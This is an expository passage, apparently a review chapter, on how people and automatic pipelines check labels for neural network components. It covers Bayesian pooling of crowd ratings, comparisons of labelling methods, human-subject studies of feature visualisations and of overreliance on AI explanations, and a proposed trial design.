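Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. These errors matter most when a concept is rare. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images contain the concept and one rater with this error rate judges them all. The rater would correctly select fewer than 40 images and wrongly select about 11,500. A majority vote of three such raters would still be wrong 13% of the time, even if their errors were independent.

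The researchers use Bayes' rule to pool the answers. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked, $\eta$ the raters' error rate, and $y$ the number of "yes" answers from $m$ raters. The probability that the concept is present is then

$$P = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

For example, take a prior probability of 10% and raters who are right 80% of the time. After a single "yes", the probability is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%. Further answers change it like this:

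| Answers | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|
| one yes | 31% |
| two yes | 64% |
| three yes | 88% |
| two yes, one no | 31% |

In the last row, a majority vote would record the concept as present, although it is more likely to be absent. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by four and each "no" divides them by four, so two "yes" votes and one "no" have the same effect as a single "yes".

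The formula assumes that raters err independently and at the same rate. If a picture of a wolf looks like a dog, all three raters may make the same mistake, and the 88% figure would be too high. The researchers tried a version that allowed a different error rate for each image, but it did slightly worse than the simple one. Perhaps even nine ratings are too few to estimate the error rate for a single image.

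Pooling cut the ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. In a simulation with 23% of answers wrong, guided sampling and pooling together needed about one-fortieth as many ratings as random sampling with majority votes. This cut the estimated cost of a large study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The combination also worked best in a test with real crowd workers on ten neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), put the raters' error rate at 13% and the total saving at a factor of about 150. Its crowd test covered only five neurons, chosen for their clear concepts. The saving evidently depends on the neurons and raters in the test, so another team may not get a factor of 40.

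The starting probability $\pi$ can be a fixed 5% or SigLIP's own estimate for each image. Using SigLIP's estimate makes the result a mixture of human and machine judgement. SigLIP on its own had an error only about 15% higher than the human study, and without SigLIP's estimates, it took roughly 800 human ratings per label to match its accuracy. A small crowd study can therefore be less accurate than a good automatic model. However, this comparison used everyday concepts from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and SigLIP would probably do worse on specialised concepts.

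### Which labelling methods came out best

The main study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. For each label, three people judged each of 180 images. The table gives the average correlation between the concept and the neuron's activations, calculated with each kind of starting probability.

| Labelling method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, fixed prior |
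|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The method normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it could use only one concept. The researchers think it did best because it is the only one of the five methods that fits its labels to the whole range of activations.

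Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than it appears in the SigLIP columns. The method used SigLIP to find its labels, and SigLIP was then also used to help choose the images and interpret the answers. With the fixed prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either classifier (p = 0.06 and 0.43), but the lead over the other three methods still was.

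Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use language models to write their labels, did no better than the simpler methods. The researchers attribute this to the two methods' focus on the strongest activations, which makes labels too specific, and to the uneven quality of their descriptions. The choice of judges could also have contributed, since crowd workers may find a simple label easier to apply than a detailed one that requires specialist knowledge. The language-model scorer similarly penalised the detailed labels written by Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts.

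All the averages are low. Many ResNet-50 neurons are polysemantic (one fires on both trains and invertebrates), and no single concept can closely match such a neuron's activations. A few ViT-B-16 neurons had much higher correlations, above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on mountain goats.

### How much the raters agreed

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. In the main study, Fleiss's kappa was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. The workers had good records, with more than 10,000 approved tasks each, but they earned five cents for a task that took about 15 seconds, or about one second per image.

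On the ten neurons in the crowd test, three of the researchers agreed with each other much more than the crowd workers did (kappa of 0.77 versus 0.40). The concepts were ordinary, so the higher agreement probably came more from attention and a shared understanding of the task than from knowledge of neural networks.

Some of the disagreement came from the labels themselves. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a person could look for in a picture. When careful people disagree about which inputs match a label, the label needs rewording even if the component behaves consistently, so the disagreements are worth examining before the judgments are averaged.

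### Sixteen people and two features

People can also write a label and then predict activations from it, as an automatic pipeline does. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAEs for image models, compared 16 people with such a pipeline on two features. The pipeline adapts simulation scoring to images by dividing each image into 16 squares and having a captioning model describe each square. Gemma names the concept from the captions and activations for five images, then predicts the feature's activation on every square of a top-and-random set of ten more. The participants worked from the images instead of captions and used a coarser scale, from 0 to 2.

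The table gives the simulation scores.

| Feature | Pipeline | Average participant | Standard deviation among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "branches" | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| "water" | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of the 16 participants. But most participants correctly identified branches and water, as Gemma did. They lost points mainly in the second task, where they had to turn a concept into numbers for parts of an image. People who do this poorly can still notice immediately that a label is wrong.

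Chiaburu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.62 between the pipeline's scores for individual images and the participants' scores, which they take as a sign that the pipeline captures label quality as people perceive it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87 and is based on only 14 images, because the feature did not activate anywhere in the other six. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since the 14 images come from two features and are not independent.

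The correlation shows that images that were hard for the pipeline tended to be hard for people too. To find out whether the pipeline can tell well-labelled features from badly labelled ones, researchers would need to compare its scores with people's scores across many features. This comparison covered only two. People and the pipeline both scored higher on "water" than on "branches", but two unrelated rankings of two features would agree half the time.

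Gemma correctly identified four of the six images on which the feature did not fire, and seven of the 16 participants identified more than four. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions in the first task. This fits the idea that a specific label helps people see where a component should not fire, although the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards and in a small group.

### What a rating of "precise" can mean

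A label can also be a logical formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, generate such labels for image models by finding the combination of concepts whose locations in the images best overlap with a neuron's activations. In a user study, they asked people to rate labels from their own method and two others in three respects:

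- aligned, if the concept appears in at least some of the highlighted regions
- precise, if the concept is as general or as specific as what the regions show
- relevant, if the concept seems useful for the network's task, such as telling kitchens from bedrooms

The participants saw a random sample of the regions where the neuron's activation fell within a given range. This is a better basis for judging labels than the top images alone, because each label belongs to one range and the ranges together cover both weak and strong activations.

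"Precise" here means that the label is "dog" rather than "animal" when all the regions show dogs. None of the ratings measures how often the neuron fires when the label applies, because participants didn't see regions that match the label but fall outside the activation range. The label "dog" can therefore get the highest ratings even if the neuron doesn't fire for most dogs.

Alignment is also a lenient test, because the concept has to appear in only some of the regions. In one comparison on a network that recognises scenes, the labels from La Rosa and Gilpin's method had an average intersection over union of 0.079 for the strongest activations. A label with an overlap that low could still count as aligned. High ratings in such a study mean that people find the labels sensible descriptions of what they saw, but don't establish that the labels predict the neuron's behaviour.

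### When the expert's description is incomplete

Experts with plenty of time can also give misleading descriptions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found this while testing an agent that explains the parts of circuits. Most of these parts were attention heads, which let a language model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed hypotheses and ran experiments on each part. GPT-5 then tried to match the agent's descriptions to those that human researchers had published for six circuits.

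The agent did fairly well but often differed from the experts, sometimes because the experts' descriptions were inaccurate. One head in Pythia-160M had the published description "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An evaluation that treated the published description as correct would have given the agent a lower score for correctly reporting the discrepancy.

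The published description may still be true of the one task it came from, in which the model has to work out who receives something in sentences such as "John gave a drink to". The head may behave more consistently there than in general text. If so, the expert's mistake was to leave out this limit on where the description applies. The labels for Karne's features also left out a limit, since the features fired on English sentences but often not on Serbian ones.

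Agreement with experts can also be misleading. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude had memorised the published findings for at least one task, and that it could guess others from superficial clues. A description that matches the experts' may therefore come from Claude's training data rather than from its experiments. The same risk applies to any label that a language model writes for a well-known component.

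Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no expert descriptions. It relies on functional interchangeability, the idea that two components with the same role should be able to replace each other. If an agent gives two heads the same description but the model behaves very differently when one replaces the other, at least one description is wrong or too vague. The test checks descriptions against the components' behaviour, and researchers can run it on many components. But a successful replacement doesn't confirm the description, because the two heads could share a role that the agent has described incorrectly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a first step that solves only some of the problems they found.

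### Making a human verdict informative

The inputs matter most, because a judge can't notice a failure that the inputs don't contain. Someone checking the label "dogs" could take images from all levels of activation, shuffle them with images returned by a search for "dog", and judge them all before seeing any activations.

Each question should be about one input, such as "Is there a dog in this picture?", so that the person can compare their answer with the activation afterwards. When asked "Does this label fit?", people may apply their own standard for how many exceptions to allow, which was the most common source of disagreement among DECODE's experts.

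Extra judges help when mistakes come from haste, but not when everyone misreads the same ambiguous label. They also cost money that could pay for more inputs. In the crowd test, fewer raters per image worked better on small budgets and more raters worked better on large ones. Someone working alone could ask a colleague to judge ten of the same images, which is enough to expose seriously unclear wording.

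Judging a specialised label requires specialist knowledge. A crowd worker might reject a correct label such as "synchronisation lock in C++" because they can't recognise one in code. For ordinary concepts such as dogs, a careful non-specialist who sees well-chosen inputs is a better judge than an expert who sees only the strongest examples.

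## Whether checking improves understanding

A person can keep bad labels out of a database by judging them carefully and still learn little about the components. Neither the ConceptViz study nor the DECODE study had a comparison group of people who used the same labels without checking them. Experiments on related tasks give some idea of what such a comparison might find.

### Three ways to measure understanding

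The feature that fires on the "'t" in "can't" had a stored label about negative contractions in general. Forward simulation tests whether someone understands the feature by showing them a new sentence, such as "I don't hear you", and asking whether the feature fires. Someone who trusts the stored label will wrongly say yes. Careful readers of a wrong label can do worse than people who guess on such sentences, so the test needs inputs for which the right and wrong labels imply different answers.

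A second measure is whether people can predict the effect of an intervention. The intervention can change the input, for example by covering part of an image, or it can change the component by steering or ablating it. A tester might show two continuations of a prompt and ask which one the model generated with the feature turned up. This is closer to what people need to know if they plan to steer a model.

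Researchers can also mix wrong labels in with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones people reject. They have to count the correct labels people reject too, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. This test measures how well people judge labels more than how well they understand the features. A person may notice that a label fails on the word "don't" without working out what the feature responds to.

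### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Asking people whether they understand is easier than any of these tests, but the answers can be misleading. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line's class depended on whether it contained a peak or a valley, hidden at a random position among similar bumps. A heatmap highlighted that part of the line but didn't show what about it determined the class. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

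For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it only partly overlapped the decisive stretch. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, the heatmap had lost most of its value, and accuracy was about 15 points lower than with a correct heatmap (95% confidence interval 7 to 22). The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

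In the group with correct heatmaps, 23 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 classes. Only 12 of them could name the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Those 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without learning the rule, or they may have struggled to put it into words. A study of labels should therefore ask for a written description as well as predictions.

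In the 70% group, whose accuracy was close to chance, 40% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group. High ratings like those the students gave ConceptViz are therefore weak evidence of understanding.

The percentages in the table don't apply directly to labels. Someone who follows a label with a precision of 0.7 will be right for 70% of the inputs that match it, whereas a misplaced heatmap can draw attention to the wrong spot.

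### Guessing which part of an image matters

An experiment on an image classifier addresses the question more directly, because it tested people's knowledge of individual components. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN). The components were units, each of which averages a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image.

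In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit. They also saw two copies of another strongly activating image, each with a square patch over a different part, and had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. This required working out what the reference images had in common and which copy left it visible.

The researchers assigned 50 crowd workers to each of five groups. One group saw photographs, and another saw feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that a program adjusts until they activate the unit as strongly as possible. A third group saw a mixture of both, a fourth saw partly blurred photographs, and a control group saw no reference images.

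Reference images raised accuracy from 60% in the control group to about 67% in the other groups. Synthetic images did not help significantly more than ordinary photographs, although many researchers had expected synthetic images to isolate what causes a unit to activate.

People without reference images still beat chance because the photographs themselves contain clues. Always choosing the copy that shows more of the main object is correct 63% of the time. Without the control group, 67% accuracy might have looked like good evidence that people had understood the units, even though they could have gained most of that advantage over guessing without any information about the units.

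Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the other participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the small gain. The fixed size of the patch may have limited the gain, since a square often can't cover the decisive part of an image without covering other parts too. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. Accuracy varied much more from unit to unit than between kinds of reference image.

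The result is relevant to labels because checking one usually starts with reading activating examples. In this test, the strongest examples alone helped people only a little in predicting the effect of an intervention. But participants saw no labels and could not try their own inputs, so the experiment did not test the later steps of checking.

### Better images and a missing control

Newer visualisations may help more. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces a method, MACO, and describes a version of the occlusion test with 191 recruits and four conditions, including a control. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives results for 174 participants in a test with the same four conditions. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw the older kind of synthetic image. Those who saw the older kind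 did not differ significantly from the control group, which is consistent with the small benefit that Zimmermann and colleagues found.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reused the test to evaluate a method that matches synthetic images to the activation patterns of real ones. The 42 participants judged nine neurons from inside ResNet-50 and chose correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL images, 88.9% with MACO images and 87.3% with the older kind.

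Those percentages correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126. VITAL's lead over MACO was eight answers, which could be due to chance. VITAL may well produce clearer images, since it also did better in a separate study with 58 participants, but that study relied mostly on ratings.

Görgün and colleagues report no control group for the occlusion test, so the 95.2% score doesn't show how much participants learned from the images. With the older kind of image, participants scored 20 points higher in this test than in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment. The neurons, the network and the participants all differed, and the questions may have been easier. If people would have scored 85% without images, even VITAL's contribution would be modest.

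### When an explanation replaces the source

Studies of how people check AI answers have better controls, although none directly concerns components. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

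The published averages don't include the share of wrong answers that each group caught, but simple algebra gives an estimate. Let $A$ be overall accuracy, $C$ the share of all answers that people accepted, $r$ the share of right answers they accepted and $d$ the share of wrong answers they caught. With 30% of answers wrong,

$$A = 0.7r + 0.3d$$

$$C = 0.7r + 0.3(1-d)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes $r$ and leaves

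$$d = \frac{A - C + 0.3}{0.6}$$

For the group with explanations, $d$ is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.40.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

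The explanation group worked fastest but missed more than half of the errors. Irons and colleagues found that it caught significantly fewer errors than the other two groups. Its members were just as confident in their judgements and trusted the AI behind the answers more.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because accepting nearly everything works well when most answers are right. If the estimated rates stayed the same and 10% of answers were wrong, the explanation group would be right 92% of the time and the full-article group 89%. If 38% were wrong, which was the failure rate in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit of labels, the figures would be 76% and 84%. Either method can therefore look better in a study that reports only overall accuracy, depending on how many errors the researchers plant.

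The explanation group could not open the article, so the experiment tested explanations as a replacement for the source, not as an addition to it. The model was also prompted to justify the answer it was given, even if that answer was wrong. In some cases it generated reasons against the answer anyway, and prompting it for objections might have helped people catch more errors.

### Arguments on one side or both

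*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared explanations that support an answer with explanations that argue both sides. The study assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and the participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve them. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

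False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
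| arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In the paper's table, false trust was highest in the group without explanations. This contradicts the paper's text, which states that reasoning traces and supporting arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. The supporting arguments did make people accept more of both right and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right answers.

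The group given two-sided explanations did best, accepting wrong answers seven percentage points less often than the group without explanations. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. The main text reports no significance tests. Two-sided explanations are promising, but a larger study would have to confirm the benefit.

Participants' ratings again did not match their performance. They rated the supporting arguments as helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 57% of the time, although people who saw the full reasoning judged slightly more answers correctly.

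### Explanations that can be checked

These effects may be so mixed partly because most explanations don't let people check the answer. According to the summary in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, because they rarely help the person verify that the answer is right.

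Suppose a model gives $x = 3$ as a solution to $x^2 - x = 6$. An explanation that substitutes 3 for $x$ gives 9 − 3 = 6, which anyone who knows arithmetic can confirm. A fluent paragraph about how to solve quadratic equations would sound just as good if the model had given $x = 4$.

Zhu and colleagues turned the idea into a measure. They divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right ($R$) or wrong ($W$) and whether a rater would judge it correctly (+) or incorrectly (−) without the explanation. In each group, $v$ is the share that raters judge correctly with the explanation. The score is the average:

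$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{R+} + v_{R-} + v_{W+} + v_{W-}\right)$$

A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 no matter how often the model is right, as with balanced accuracy. This scoring avoids the problem with overall accuracy in the study of extracted facts.

The researchers also tested 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics. Each student judged eight answers with the model's justification and eight without. Accuracy was 80.9% with justifications and 83.6% without, a difference of about four of the 152 judgements in each condition. The sample is far too small to show that justifications do harm. These students were also good enough at mathematics to check most of the answers on their own, which left little room for justifications to help.

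Their other experiments used language models as raters. Rewriting justifications in a clearer or more professional style did not consistently help raters catch errors. Adding the results of an outside fact-check to factual answers did help, raising $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.03 to 0.09. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because the fact-check results gave raters new information instead of better prose. Whether human raters would benefit as much is unknown.

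### Committing to an answer first

Another way to reduce overreliance is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied this and other cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before they accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, they found that these features can reduce overreliance.

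Forming an opinion first takes extra effort on every item, including those the machine got right. If it adds 30 seconds per label, 1,000 labels take more than eight hours longer. That may be worthwhile when checking a shortlist of features in a safety audit, but not when browsing.

Reducing overreliance also doesn't guarantee better judgement. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several interventions on people who received advice from language models. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, the interventions reduced overreliance but did not make people better at accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones (appropriate reliance).

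In Irons and colleagues' study, the group that saw three passages caught more wrong answers than the full-article group (an estimated 81% against 74%) but accepted fewer right ones (84% against 91%), and its overall accuracy was no higher. If people checking labels became more suspicious in the same way, they would discard more good labels as well as more bad ones.

### What carries over to component labels

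The clearest lesson for labels is that an interface should not show a language model's defence of a label in place of the component's activations, which would be an easy mistake to make. In Irons and colleagues' study, the harm was mainly to answers that combined information from several parts of an article, while the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy on simple facts. Most labels summarise many examples, so they resemble the answers that combined information.

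Activating examples are better evidence, but they differ from the retrieved passages, which came from an article that contained the right answer. A component's strongest examples can all fit a wrong label, as in the dalmatian example, so people could rely too much on a label even while looking at real data.

An interface can apply the idea of two-sided explanations by showing close negatives (similar inputs that don't activate the component) beside the activating examples. Evidence from human studies for two-sided explanations is weak, but close negatives are still worth showing because they expose labels that are too broad.

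Fok and Weld's argument suggests that labels should be well suited to human checking. Someone with access to a model can test a label by typing in a sentence and seeing whether the feature fires, whereas an exam candidate who can't solve a physics problem has no easy way to test the AI's answer. However, testing a few sentences can't verify the whole label.

Overreliance is harder to define for labels because they have no ground truth. In the answer-checking studies, the researchers knew which answers were wrong. With labels, the recorded activations are certain, but whether accepting an imperfect label is a mistake depends on what the label is used for.

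Expertise could also change the results. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were crowd workers or students, and Irons and colleagues note that professionals may be less inclined to accept a model's explanation. Consistent with this, DECODE's experts largely ignored the automatic scores. But the expert who read the labels first misjudged some of them, so there is still a case for experts committing to an opinion before reading a label.

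All these experiments also required participants to judge every item, so they can't measure the errors caused by skipping the check. Researchers who use labels in their daily work can skip it, and this could cause more errors than poor judgement does.

### A trial that could answer the question

A trial on component labels would need at least five groups:

| Group | What participants do before the test |
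|---|---|
| No label | nothing, as a control for clues in the test itself |
| Label only | read the label |
| Label and examples | read the label beside activating examples |
| Checking | describe the component from its examples, test the description on new inputs, then see the label and confirm, revise or reject it |
| Inherited label | read the final label that someone in the checking group produced |

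The checking group will spend longer on each component, so the group with labels and examples should get the same time. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the extra time rather than from checking.

The researchers could plant errors like this:

1. Choose about 60 features and record their activations on a large body of text.
2. Write a sound label for each feature and confirm on separate text that its precision and recall are high.
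3. Have the same explainer write a flawed label of similar length and style. It might be too broad or too narrow, or describe a meaning when the feature responds to spelling.
4. Show each participant one of the two labels at random, with about a third of them flawed.

Labels taken from unrelated features would be too easy to catch. The design doesn't require anyone to know the one true label, because the recorded activations show how well each version predicts the feature. But the design covers only features that a short label can fit, so the researchers should add some messy features with their original labels and use them only to test predictions.

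The main outcome should be how accurately people predict the feature's activation on new inputs. Half of these inputs should activate the feature, and the rest should include some that closely resemble them but don't activate it. Participants should also choose which of two continuations came from a steered model and write down what they think the feature does. The researchers should separately report the share of flawed labels that participants reject and the share of sound labels they accept, along with the time taken.

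The number of participants depends on how much people differ. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of accuracy between people and $\delta$ for the smallest difference worth detecting, a trial with an 80% chance of finding that difference needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people per group. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, $\sigma$ ranged from about 0.13 to 0.24. A value of 0.17 and a difference of ten percentage points give about 45 people per group, or 225 in total.

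Recruiting that many interpretability researchers would be difficult. Students with some training could take part in the full trial instead. A smaller group of experts could each try two conditions, reading labels beside examples and checking labels, with different features in each. If the difference between an expert's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, about 18 experts would be enough to detect the same ten-point difference. Half of them should start with each condition, because people who have learned to check labels may keep checking them in the reading condition. In a final phase, the experts could choose which labels to check, which would show how often they skip checking when it is optional.

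Comparing the last two groups would show where any benefit comes from. If people who inherit checked labels predict as well as those who did the checking, the benefit comes from the better labels, and one person's checking can help everyone who uses the database. If the checking group predicts better, people learn something from testing a component that they don't learn from reading the corrected label. If the checking group catches more flawed labels but predicts no better than the group that only read labels and examples, checking is useful for quality control but does little to improve understanding.
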